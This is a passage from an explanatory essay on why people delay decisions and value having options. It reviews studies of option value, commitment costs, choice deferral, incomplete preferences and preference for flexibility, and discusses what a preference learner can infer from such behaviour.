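|---|---|---|
| All residents | $1,152 | $665 |
| Result fairly certain | $1,171 | $512 |
| Result very uncertain | $1,128 | $877 |

A second vote cut the average of $1,152 by $487, or about 42 percent, with no significant difference between a delay of one year and one of five. The estimates are rough (the 95 percent interval for the $1,152 is $938 to $3,525), but the reduction is statistically significant. Corrigan, Kling and Zhao later reported that commitment costs in such surveys can be "quite large".

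The bottom rows don't fit so well. With a second vote on offer, people who faced more uncertainty had more to gain from waiting, so they should have been willing to pay less now. Instead, their average was $365 higher, though the difference wasn't significant. Corrigan suggests that residents' real uncertainty may have been about how much they would enjoy cleaner water, which the survey couldn't vary. The fall in the top row may also have another cause. People offered a second vote also read that scientists would look into other ways of cleaning the lake, which may have made them doubt the proposed plan.

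Neither of these problems affects a test with real purchases by Bazzani, Caputo and colleagues (2015), in *Testing commitment cost in food choices*. They stopped 248 shoppers at a large supermarket in Bologna and offered them apple sauce, which was new to most Italians. Everyone tasted the sauces without knowing which was which. Each shopper then made eight choices between two sauces and buying nothing, and had to go through with one of the eight, picked at random. From these choices the researchers worked out how much extra people would pay for two small cups with a "local" or an "organic" label:

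| What shoppers were offered | Extra for local | Extra for organic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | €0.53 | €0.80 |
| Information about the labels before choosing | €0.70 | €1.07 |
| The same information after shopping | €0.42 | €0.92 |
| The right to return the sauce after shopping | €0.96 | €1.14 |

The right to return the sauce raised both figures. Information beforehand raised the figure for organic sauce, though with weaker statistical support in one of the two analyses. The promise of later information made no significant difference, even though the theory's distinctive claim is that a reason to wait matters. Bazzani and colleagues think the labels may explain this, because people can't check whether a sauce is organic even after eating it. This also makes the effect of the return offer a little puzzling, since shoppers could learn almost nothing about the labels before they left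 the store. Only one shopper returned the sauce, and the offer may simply have reassured people.

Across these studies, the right to undo a trade usually changes prices in the direction the theory predicts. There is less evidence that people hold back because they expect news, and most of it comes from Clear Lake.

### What does a sum for a wilderness stand for?

Contingent valuation matters most for places few people visit, because existence value barely shows up in markets. If someone would pay $40 a year to keep a distant forest wild, the $40 may reflect more than how glad they are that it exists.

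But the $40 may include more than existence value. Suppose Erin would pay $25 because she is glad the forest is there and $15 because botanists are still surveying it and might find something useful. If they finish and find nothing, she will pay only $25. A planner who treated the full $40 as existence value and counted it every year for decades would overstate how much she values the forest's existence by more than half.

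Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, suggest splitting the work between two surveys. The usual kind would ask the public about the benefits of preserving or developing a place in a given period. The other would ask the planner how much it would be worth to have information about future benefits before the next decision, assuming the land is still wild then. They admit that the second question is complicated and intend it for "a sophisticated decision maker". But the split works only if members of the public answer the narrow question they are asked, and someone who has heard about the botanists may take them into account anyway.

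Their own calculation of option value, which didn't need a survey, concerned a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. The plant grows back every year without replanting and resists several diseases. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and that of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The option value of leaving the land wild was still $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that much. All of this value comes from cheaper corn, so it would exist even if nobody cared about the mountains themselves.

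The form of the question also determines whether a survey's answers are too high or too low. If Erin pays to protect the forest for one more year, she can wait for the botanists' news, and the value of that news raises her answer. Paying to protect it forever is a commitment, so the same news gives her a reason to hold back. In Corrigan's example of a wilderness that developers are about to destroy, people who wrongly assume that they can decide later will name too low a sum. By contrast, a city can wait before turning an empty lot into a park, and a survey that leaves this out may overstate what people would pay today.

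Most surveys don't mention later decisions. Corrigan sent such a survey to visitors to Clear Lake, and their answers looked more like those of residents who had only one vote. But visitors and residents may want different things from a lake, so he drew no firm conclusion.

### Oil wells and attic insulation

Oil drilling is a cleaner test than any survey of whether investments reflect the value of waiting. A company can't get back what it spends on a well, but it can delay drilling because the oil will still be in the ground next year. Terminal value isn't a serious rival explanation for the delay, since oil companies don't value undrilled land for its own sake.

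In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Ryan Kellogg (2014) compared records of drilling in Texas with the oil price volatility that traders expected. Kellogg inferred their expectations from the prices of options on oil futures, so the measure of uncertainty didn't depend on the drilling it was meant to explain. When expected volatility rose, companies drilled less, by about as much as would be optimal under the theory. An observer who didn't know about volatility could mistake this response for a change in how much the companies valued leaving land undrilled for its own sake.

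Household choices are harder to interpret. Households often turn down insulation and efficient appliances that look like excellent investments. Jerry Hausman (1979) estimated from purchases of room air conditioners that people discount future energy savings at about 20 percent a year, much more than the interest they could earn at a bank. This high rate could mean that people are very impatient, but Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf (1993), in *Energy Conservation Investment*, proposed that it might reflect option value. A household can't resell attic insulation after installing it, and the savings depend on future energy prices, so even a household with an ordinary discount rate may have good reason to wait.

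The landowner from the previous section, who did best to wait until the building would be worth twice its cost, illustrates how large this effect could be. With a payout rate of 4 percent, the building's income at that point is 8 percent of its cost. An observer who assumes that people invest as soon as an investment pays for itself would mistake option value for impatience, concluding that the owner discounts the future at 8 percent when the true rate is 4 percent.

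This model reaches Hausman's 20 percent only if volatility is about 51 percent a year, far more than household energy prices usually vary. Alan Sanstad, Carl Blumstein and Steven Stoft (1995) made a similar objection in *How High Are Option Values in Energy-Efficiency Investments?* Using Hassett and Metcalf's own model and data, they found that option value fell well short of explaining the high rates. Option value also explains some purchases better than others. A family can put off insulating the attic, but if its air conditioner breaks in July, it has to buy one model or another without waiting.

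Metcalf and Hassett later found a simpler explanation for part of the puzzle. In *Measuring the Energy Savings from Home Improvement Investments* (1999), they used households' energy bills to work out how much attic insulation had saved. The median return was 9.7 percent, which was less than engineers and manufacturers had promised and close to what a standard finance model would require for an investment of that risk. So at least some of the people who turned down insulation may have done so because they correctly doubted the promised savings, not because they were impatient or waiting for more information.

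### Can people learn to wait?

In the field, researchers rarely know exactly what the best moment to invest would have been. Ryan Oprea, Daniel Friedman and Steven Anderson (2009) controlled this in a laboratory experiment, *Learning to Wait*. Participants watched the value of an investment move up and down at random. At any time they could pay a fixed cost and collect the current value, but the opportunity might also disappear while they waited. As in the landowner's problem, the best plan is to invest when the value first reaches a certain threshold:

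V\* = (1 + w\*) × C

C is the cost, and w\* is the premium a person should hold out for before giving up the option to wait. The landowner's premium was 1. The researchers varied w\* by changing how the value moved and how likely the opportunity was to disappear.

People invested close to the right point on average when the best premium was low, but too early when it was medium or high. They did hold out for a higher premium in treatments where the best premium was higher, and with practice their thresholds moved close to the best ones by the last 20 rounds.

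Participants played for money throughout, so the change was in their skill at waiting. A preference learner that assumed they had always waited as long as was best would attribute the change to something else. If a landowner whose best threshold is twice the cost builds at one and a half times the cost, such a learner could conclude that the owner dislikes the sight of an empty plot, or that the owner expects volatility of about 12 percent instead of 20. Both explanations would fit the date on which the owner builds, but so would the true one, that the owner hasn't had much practice.

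## Why else do people put off a choice?

Option value gives people a good reason to wait, but they also put off choices when they have nothing to gain by waiting. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't decide between them and bought neither. If the shop had offered only one, he would happily have bought it. Psychologists use the term "choice deferral" for declining to choose now when acceptable alternatives are on offer. An observer who knew only about option value would conclude that Schelling expected to learn more about encyclopedias, which may not be true.

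### Does a second good offer make people wait?

The best-known experiments on deferral are in Tversky and Shafir's *Choice under Conflict* (1992). In one, people imagined that they were considering buying a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day sale. They could buy, or wait until they had learned more about the models. One group read only about a popular Sony for $99, well below its list price. A second group also read about a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, another bargain. A third group read about the Sony and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105.

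| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony only | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony and good Aiwa | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony and inferior Aiwa | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding the good Aiwa raised the share of people who waited by 12 points. If people gave each alternative, including waiting, a fixed value and picked the highest, a second player could not have raised that share.

This also counts against a simple option-value account in which waiting is worth the same amount whatever is on offer. But a better account can explain it, because a harder choice can make information more valuable. Suppose Felix knows that a player is equally likely to be worth 16 or 4 more to him than its price, and that waiting to find out reduces his gain by 2. If the shop has one player, he would buy it whatever he learned, so he should buy it now and gain 10 on average. Now suppose the shop has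 two players, one worth 16 more than its price and the other 4, and he doesn't know which is which. Buying now still gains him 10 on average, while waiting lets him pick the better one and gain 16 − 2 = 14. An inferior second player would make no difference, since he would never buy it.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way because nobody promised the participants any information. People who had earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire could swap it for a metal pen that cost a little over $2 in shops, and 75 percent did. When they could choose between that pen and a pair of plastic ones at a similar price, only 47 percent swapped. Those who kept the money could still buy a pen later, but not at this discount.

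*Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) found that people deferred more often when the alternatives were close in attractiveness. The effect shrank if people had first practised trading the alternatives off against money. Perhaps practice made the choice easier, but it may also have taught people what they wanted, leaving them less reason to wait. Five later studies in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* (Dhar and Nowlis) found that time pressure reduced deferral when the choice involved a lot of conflict, but not when it involved little. This fits an explanation based on difficulty better than one based on option value, because time pressure now doesn't make later information less useful.

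However, the basic effect may not be real. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reviewed the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. Their results cast doubt on the findings of Tversky and Shafir and on those of Dhar, and they concluded that researchers had yet to show a robust link between conflict and deferral. A preference learner therefore shouldn't assume that people wait because two offers are close.

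### What if people can't rank their options?

Schelling may have had no preference between the encyclopedias. Economists call preferences incomplete when a person neither prefers one of two things nor finds them equally good. A small bonus helps to distinguish this from indifference. If Schelling had found the two books equally good, he would have chosen one if it cost a dollar less, but if he couldn't compare them, he might still have been unable to choose. This is a problem for preference learners because a reward function gives every state a number, and any two numbers can be compared.

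Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used the bonus in an experiment with two sessions a week apart. People chose between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. They could commit to one in the first session and earn slightly more, or wait and choose in the second. The researchers counted people as undecided if they gave up the extra money to wait, and concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Their earlier paper, *Are preferences incomplete?* (2004), found some indecision in two-thirds of the participants whose choices fitted their theory. Their measure of incompleteness averaged about 17 percent.

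The inference depends on an assumption. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) states that a person is undecided between two things if and only if they would strictly rather postpone the choice than commit to either. But someone who knows exactly what they want today may still give up the bonus for ordinary option value, because they think a bill could arrive during the week and make the sure sum more attractive. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) adds other explanations that such experiments leave open, including unstable preferences, costly learning and a liking for leaving things to chance.

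Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real goods and a wider range of choices. Their participants at the University of St Andrews saw all 26 combinations of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to pick a headset each time, while the other could click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, everyone made a final choice from one combination, which the computer picked at random, and one participant in four won the headset they had chosen. For the winners, deferring cost £1 and changing an earlier choice cost £4 in the first experiment. In the second, these costs were £0.50 and £6.

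These costs show how likely a change of mind has to be before deferral makes sense. Suppose a participant thinks there is a chance q of later wanting a different headset, and that switching would then be worth at least £6. Choosing now risks the larger cost with chance q, while deferring means paying the smaller one for certain. So deferral pays in the first experiment if

4q > 1, or q > 1/4

and in the second if

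6q > 0.5, or q > 1/12

An option-value account therefore doesn't need much uncertainty, at least in the second experiment. But it does predict more deferral when people expect new information. In the first experiment, participants could try out the headsets before their final choice, and in the second they learned nothing new. They deferred in 3.8 combinations on average in the first and 4.8 in the second, which wasn't a significant difference. (The comparison isn't clean, since deferring was also cheaper in the second.)

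About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those who did deferred in nearly half of the headset combinations they saw. For 81 percent of them, a model of incomplete preferences fitted better than a model of rational choice. In the incomplete-preferences model, people choose only when they prefer one headset to all the others on offer. For example, one participant preferred headsets V and Z to both W and Y, but deferred when offered only V and Z and again when offered all four.

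The model fitted 30 percent of the deferrers perfectly, but the researchers compared it with a weak alternative, the rational-choice model, in which every deferral is a mistake. They didn't test a model in which people wait because they might change their minds. They also acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

One result fits neither indecision nor option value. The first experiment included five "choices" with only one headset. Among the 147 people who could defer and had passed a quiz on the instructions, 58 deferred on at least one of these, though deferring could only cost them money. The researchers left these 58 people out of the main analysis because it was unclear what their other deferrals meant, but report that the main results hold with them included.

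### Indecision without any delay

Indecision can be tested more cleanly without a delay, because then no news can arrive. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked people to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn held red and black balls in known proportions, which changed in 21 steps from all red to all black. The other held an unknown mixture that stayed the same. A winning bet paid €15. Instead of choosing an urn themselves, people could let a fair random device pick it.

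Under the standard theories, a person should use the random device at most once, at the step where the two urns seem equally good. About half of the participants used it several times. They hardly ever did so in a second experiment, where the choice was between a risky bet and a sure payment, so carelessness probably doesn't explain it. Some people may simply like randomising. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report a follow-up in which people were asked to pay a small amount for the random device. Of those who had used it more than once, half were never willing to pay, which suggests indecision, and about a third always were.

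Halevy and colleagues found a way to rule out more of these explanations. People bet on which of two shapes was larger, and said what chance of winning a lottery would be as good as each bet. They could give a range instead of a single figure. If the lottery's chance fell inside their range, they got either the bet or the lottery, with equal chances. Suppose someone gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both shapes. This person accepts a 50-50 mix of the left bet and a 55 percent lottery instead of the lottery alone, and likewise for the right bet. Someone who can rank everything and likes mixing should be at least as happy with an equal blend of the two mixes. But exactly one of the bets will win, so the blend gives a 52.5 percent chance of winning whichever shape is larger, and nobody who wants the money should accept that instead of 55 percent.

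Many choices in the experiment fitted the standard theory, in which a person has definite beliefs. The ones that didn't were often impossible to reconcile with any complete preferences of this general kind. People also tended to take longer when they gave a range, which suggests they were thinking about it.

Incomplete preferences seem to exist, but they may not come up often. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found that about 40 percent of people expressed them when choosing between gambles, and that those people did so infrequently. Some people who seem undecided may instead be indifferent between the options. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let people select more than one item at a time and found that their revealed preferences typically included some ties.

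Outside the laboratory, indecision and option value can also overlap. If Schelling goes home to think about what he wants from an encyclopedia, he may learn the answer just by thinking. The headset experiments offer some evidence that people learn this way. Among participants who had to choose every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 percent with each new combination, even though nobody told them anything new.

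### Waiting for news that changes nothing

News has option value only if it might change what a person does. In the notation used for Ana, if the same action is best for every θ, then L equals P and quasi-option value is zero. People sometimes wait for news even when it would not change their choice.

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, also from 1992, Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and found a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer ended the next day, but they could pay $5 to keep it open for one more day. Among students who read that they had passed, 54 percent would buy the holiday and 30 percent would pay to wait. Among those who read that they had failed, the figures were 57 and 31 percent. But when students read that they would get their results in two days, in time to decide if they paid the $5, only 32 percent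 would buy and 61 percent would pay to wait.

Many of the students seem to have been paying for a result that wouldn't affect their plans. But these are averages over different groups. If some students wanted the holiday only as a celebration and about as many wanted it only as a consolation, the averages would match even though the $5 was well spent.

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, found that people who wait for useless information then use it. In one of Shafir's studies, which Princeton University describes in a feature on his work, dialysis nurses said whether they would donate a kidney to a relative. When they knew from the start that they were a match, 44 percent were willing, compared with 65 percent when they first had to decide whether to take a test to find out.

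A nurse who takes the test and then agrees to donate looks like a clear example of option value, because she waited for news and acted on it. Only the comparison with the other group suggests that waiting itself changed some people's minds. A person's choice after a delay may therefore be a poor guide to what they would have chosen without it.

Some people wait even when they already have the facts. *Weighing waiting* (2007), a study of course registration and shopping decisions, suggests that they do it to feel more confident. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen and colleagues, 2015) reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and gave them no extra flexibility. They seem to follow a rule of thumb that important decisions deserve time. The rule may often be good advice, but it makes a delay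 look like a response to uncertainty when the person may only be responding to the decision's importance.

### Do too many options put people off?

Another popular explanation is choice overload, the idea that people give up when they have too many options. In the most famous experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a supermarket. When the table held 6 jams, 30 percent of the shoppers who stopped bought jam, compared with 3 percent when it held 24.

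Later studies often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined data from 63 experimental conditions and 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. The results varied a lot between studies, and in some, people did better with more choice. Collins points out in *Not the jam study again* that one of the studies in that review repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket and found no effect.

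Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) reached a different conclusion in *Choice Overload*, a meta-analysis of 99 comparisons with 7,202 participants. They argued that overload is real but depends on how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they are trying to buy something or just browsing. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because positive and negative effects can average out to zero. But a model with four explanatory factors can also fit noise more easily than a simple average can.

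On either view, an observer can infer little from the number of options alone. In the headset experiments, people were no more likely to put off choosing with five headsets than with two.

### What can an observer infer from a delay?

If Ana ignores the news about her mother, she does better by 1 to let the room, so if she keeps it, something has to make up the difference. Let T be her total pleasure in having the room empty, Q the value of the news, and D what she would give up to avoid deciding today. Her choice shows only that

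T + Q + D ≥ 1

A learner that attributes everything to Q rather than T may wrongly infer that a person is waiting for news. It would conclude that the student's holiday plans depend on the exam, or that Schelling expected to read a review. An assistant that made this mistake with Ana might keep sending her information when she needs help comparing the choices she already has.

Gerasimou (2020), in *The Decision-Conflict Logit*, offers a simple way to leave room for difficulty. Each item on offer has a weight that reflects its appeal, and waiting has a weight w that may depend on which items are on offer:

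chance of waiting = w / (w + total weight of the items on offer)

In the CD player example, the Sony's weight is set at 1. When it was the only player on offer, 34 percent of people waited, so w was about 0.52. When an equally popular Aiwa joined it, 46 percent waited, so w must have risen to about 1.7. If w had stayed the same, only about 20 percent would have waited. A learner that kept w fixed would have to conclude that the Sony had lost about 70 percent of its appeal, although nothing about it had changed. The replications suggest that w usually rises much less than this, if at all, when the alternatives conflict, so the learner should estimate w from behaviour. However, w alone doesn't show whether people are waiting for news or avoiding a hard decision.

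People may also delay just because the offers are poor. *Decide To Defer* (Su, 2023), a small study of 45 people, found that the average value of the options predicted deferral better than their similarity did. If Ana turns down a low rent, the most likely explanation may be that she hopes for a higher one.

How much a learner can infer from a delay also depends on who is delaying. In the headset experiments, about two-thirds of the people who could defer never did, and those who did tended to score higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. A learner should therefore compare Ana's delay with how she usually decides. If she puts off all kinds of decisions, the empty room is weak evidence about her mother or her taste for quiet. If she normally decides on the spot, she probably has a specific reason to wait, and a well-informed observer may be able to work out what it is.

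People's choices may be a better guide to what they want when they are free to wait. In the headset experiments, 71 percent of people who could defer never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 percent of those who had to choose every time. Most of this gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Adjusting for this shrinks the gap from 14 points to about 4. The unadjusted gap was much larger among the most indecisive third of participants, with 78 percent consistent when they could defer and 47 percent when they could not, while the most decisive third did about equally well either way. So a survey that forces everyone to answer will probably get its least reliable answers from the people who would have preferred to wait.

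## Can having options be valued for its own sake?

Being free to wait may help people choose well, but some people may also want that freedom for its own sake. Suppose Ana's mother moves in with Ana's brother for good, so Ana has no more news to wait for. Ana doesn't particularly like empty rooms, and she will probably rent this one out. But she dislikes the thought of having next year already settled, and she would give up some rent to keep it open.

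Ana gladly takes a tenant who is happy to leave after a year, so a liking for the empty room doesn't explain why she wants to keep next year open. Option value doesn't explain it either, because she already knows what she will do next year. She likes having the choice itself. That is a terminal preference, but its object is a set of things she could do, so it needs a third category alongside liking a state and keeping options open while waiting for information.

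The third category also gives a preference learner one more way to explain the same behaviour. Let C be what having the choice is worth to Ana in itself. When she kept the room empty in the original example, her choice showed only that

T + Q + C + D ≥ 1

where T, Q and D still stand for her pleasure in the empty room, the value of the news and her reluctance to decide today.

Economists say that people have a preference for flexibility if they prefer a larger set of later alternatives to a smaller one. Such people may expect to use the extra alternatives, or they may just like having them.

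### Choosing a menu in advance

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) describes someone who has to choose a menu now for a dinner several months away. If she knows exactly what she will want, a menu is worth as much to her as its best dish, so she would never prefer a menu with fish and lamb to each of the menus with only one of them. If she does prefer the larger menu to each of the smaller ones, the natural explanation is that she doesn't know which dish she will want.

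Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this into a theory. It assumes that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. It also assumes that if adding some dishes to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer version of that menu doesn't either. Anyone whose choices meet these conditions acts as if the value of a menu x were

V(x) = Σₛ max { U(b, s) : b in x }

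Each s is a taste the person might have by dinner time, and U(b, s) is the worth of dish b to someone with that taste, weighted by how likely the taste is. For each possible taste, we take the value of the best dish on the menu, then add up these values. Using the theory, the observer can infer the possible tastes from choices between menus, without needing a list of them beforehand.

Ana's original problem fits the formula if we treat the news about her mother as the thing that settles her taste. These are her weighted values for three uses of the room next year, including a home gym that she has never much wanted:

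| Use of the room next year | Her mother needs it | Her mother doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| House her mother | 7 | 0 |
| Let it | 2 | 2 |
| Make it a gym | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If she can only house her mother, the room is worth 7. If she can either house her mother or rent it out, the room is worth 7 + 2 = 9. The extra 2 is her quasi-option value, so for Kreps a preference for flexibility is a kind of option value, and it belongs in the value function. Adding the gym as an option doesn't change the room's value, because the gym is never her best option.

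### Counting the options

Amartya Sen has argued that freedom of choice matters beyond what people get from it. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. We would miss this difference if we looked only at each person's best or chosen option.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to measure such freedom and proposed three axioms:

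- Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- Two items offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

These axioms sound harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, by number of items. Fish alone offers as much freedom as lamb alone, so by the third axiom fish and pasta offer as much as lamb and pasta. Repeating this step shows that all menus of two dishes offer equal freedom. Since fish and lamb together offer more freedom than fish alone, adding pasta to both menus shows that three dishes offer more than two. The same steps work for menus of any length.

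Pattanaik and Xu called this rule naive. Under it, a second, nearly identical tenant adds as much to Ana's freedom as the chance to house her mother. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares counting with a ranking based on how widely the options range, under which the extra tenant would add little. Sen objected that three dreadful options don't give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones, so he wanted to consider preferences too. This is hard to do consistently. Gravel (1998), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, proved that the combined ranking is fully transitive only if the person's preferences already favour whatever offers more freedom.

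The gym shows how the two theories differ:

| What Ana can do next year | Value for Kreps | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| House her mother | 7 | 1 |
| Let the room | 4 | 1 |
| Either of these | 9 | 2 |
| Either of these, or make a gym | 9 | 3 |

An item that Ana would never choose adds value to a menu in Pattanaik and Xu's ranking but not in Kreps's. If she would pay even a little to keep the gym on the list but would never build it, option value can't be her reason for paying. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, treats the two rankings as special cases of one approach that compares menus under a collection of possible preferences. Depending on which preferences the collection contains, either unchosen items have no value or every item has the same value in itself.

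### Does Ana secretly want a gym?

This test is hard to apply because choices between menus can't show that someone "really would never build it". As Dekel and colleagues point out, a person who just prefers longer menus to shorter ones satisfies all of Kreps's conditions. An observer can therefore always describe her as someone with uncertain tastes. If Ana pays to keep the gym available, the observer can add a state in which she takes up weightlifting. To rule that out, the observer needs other evidence, such as whether Ana uses the gym when she has the chance.

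The same example reveals a further problem. Suppose Gita always prefers the longer menu, and the possible dishes are fish, lamb and pasta. One account is that she will crave one of the three, which will be worth 2 to her, while the others will be worth 1 each. Another is that she will have one of these three rankings:

| | First taste | Second taste | Third taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 0 |
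| Lamb | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under both accounts, a menu of two dishes is worth 5 in total, a menu of three is worth 6, and a menu of one is worth less than either. So the accounts describe different people who would choose the same menus.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose Gita's menu has fish on it and a coin toss between lamb and pasta, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and lamb. Under the first account, the menu is worth 5 with or without the new toss. Under the second, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because a Gita with the second taste would want the new toss. Whether she cares about it tells the accounts apart. In general, if people's later tastes follow the standard theory of choice under risk, their choices between such menus determine which tastes they consider possible. (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) later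 found that two of the original paper's characterisations needed stronger axioms.)

The method relies on Gita not caring whether the restaurant offers to toss a coin between dishes already on the menu. Someone who counted every coin toss as another option would care, so offering lotteries may identify some people who like long menus for their own sake. But others who like long menus for their own sake might reasonably think that a coin toss gives them no new freedom.

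Even with lotteries, menu choices don't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is, because the formula contains only the product of the two. Ana values housing her mother at 7, which could be a 50 percent chance of something worth 14 or a 70 percent chance of something worth 10. In the second case, the value of a year's rent would also have to change, to about 2.9 if her mother needed the room and 6.7 if not. Earlier sections avoided this problem by assuming that a unit of rent is worth the same to Ana whatever happens to her mother. An observer can't assume this if Ana's need for money might depend heavily on whether her mother needs the room.

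Economists have solved this problem in two ways, both of which need more data. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, add the choices people later make from their menus. If Ana ends up housing her mother in 70 percent of such situations, an observer can take the chance to be 70 percent and then infer from her menu choices how much it matters to her. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, instead uses observable events, such as a doctor's report on Ana's mother. In the published version, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), such an event changes how likely each taste is, but not how strong it is.

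### When an extra option makes things worse

A dislike of temptation can hide both kinds of preference for flexibility. In the model of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), a person has a considered ranking u and a temptation ranking v, and a menu is worth

max (u + v) − max v

Suppose Hal gives fruit a considered value of 5 and cake a considered value of 0, but cake has a temptation value of 3 and fruit has none. A kitchen with only fruit is worth 5 to him. Adding cake lowers the kitchen's value to 2, even though he still eats the fruit, because resisting the cake subtracts 3.

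Now suppose Hal also likes having a choice of snacks, which is worth 3 to him. The two effects cancel, so an observer who offers him a cake for the kitchen will find him indifferent and might wrongly conclude that he doesn't care about choice. The same could happen if he might have a good reason to want the cake, such as a visit from his niece.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus gives a menu no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. Dekel and colleagues give a case where this fails. Sweet snacks might tempt a person on some days and salty ones on others. For that person, a menu with a healthy snack and both temptations is worse than a menu with the healthy snack and either temptation alone.

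### Doors that disappear

In *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004), people played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where every click earned a few cents at random. Players had a fixed number of clicks, and moving to another room used one up. For some players, all the doors stayed open. For others, any door they weren't using shrank with every click and vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit.

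In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for players whose doors stayed open. Players would have earned the most by staying in one room throughout. Compared with that maximum, they gave up 14 percent of their earnings when doors could vanish and 8 percent when they couldn't.

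Those figures don't prove that players made a mistake, because they had to explore to learn what the rooms paid. So in the second experiment, some players read beforehand that all three rooms paid the same on average, and others had 50 practice clicks. These players switched a little less, but the threat of losing a door had about the same effect as before. In the third experiment, some players also lost 3 cents for every switch, and the threat still increased switching by a factor of about two or more.

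The fourth experiment comes closest to testing whether people want options for their own sake. The rooms now paid different amounts on average (2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents), and some players could bring back a vanished door by pressing a button.

| What happened to unused doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed open | 6.1 |
| They vanished for good | 12.8 |
| They vanished, but players could restore them free | 10.4 |
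| They vanished, but players could restore them for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They vanished, but players could restore them for 30 cents | 12.1 |

When restoring a door was free, a player could always get into all three rooms. Kreps's theory and a preference for having more options therefore both predict no extra switching. But players still switched much more than when the doors stayed open. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were trying to avoid the unpleasantness of watching a door disappear, rather than seeking flexibility.

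This is good evidence that a dislike of loss explains much of the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out some desire for flexibility. Only 91 people took part across the five versions, so free restoration may have reduced switching by too little for the experiment to detect. An observer might infer that someone who keeps going back to the 2.5-cent room likes it or expects to need it later, but neither has to be true.

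### Paying to decide for oneself

Other experiments test whether people will pay to make a decision themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) had people either choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand the decision to an agent with somewhat different interests. Each person stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent to hand over the decision. At that effort, keeping control and handing it over should be equally attractive. The researchers then turned the two outcomes into ordinary lotteries and asked the same people what each was worth to them. People valued the lottery based on handing over the decision about 17 percent more on average, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge. But the decision also affected the agent, so some people may have liked having power over somebody else.

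Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, studied only people's control over their own earnings. Participants could bet that they would answer a quiz question correctly, or that their partner would answer a different one. They also estimated the chances of both. To earn the most according to their own estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. Overconfidence doesn't explain this gap, because it is measured against their own estimates. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control. According to an earlier version of the paper, people chose control 20 percent more often than they would have if their beliefs had been accurate and they had cared only about money. About a third of that excess could be explained only by a liking for control.

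The cleanest test so far is *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026). The gain from choosing for yourself has two parts:

gain = (your best option − what a delegate would get you, on average) + d

The bracketed term is the instrumental benefit of choosing, and d is the value of choosing in itself. If all the options are equally good, the bracketed term is zero, so anything a person gives up to be able to choose must be due to d.

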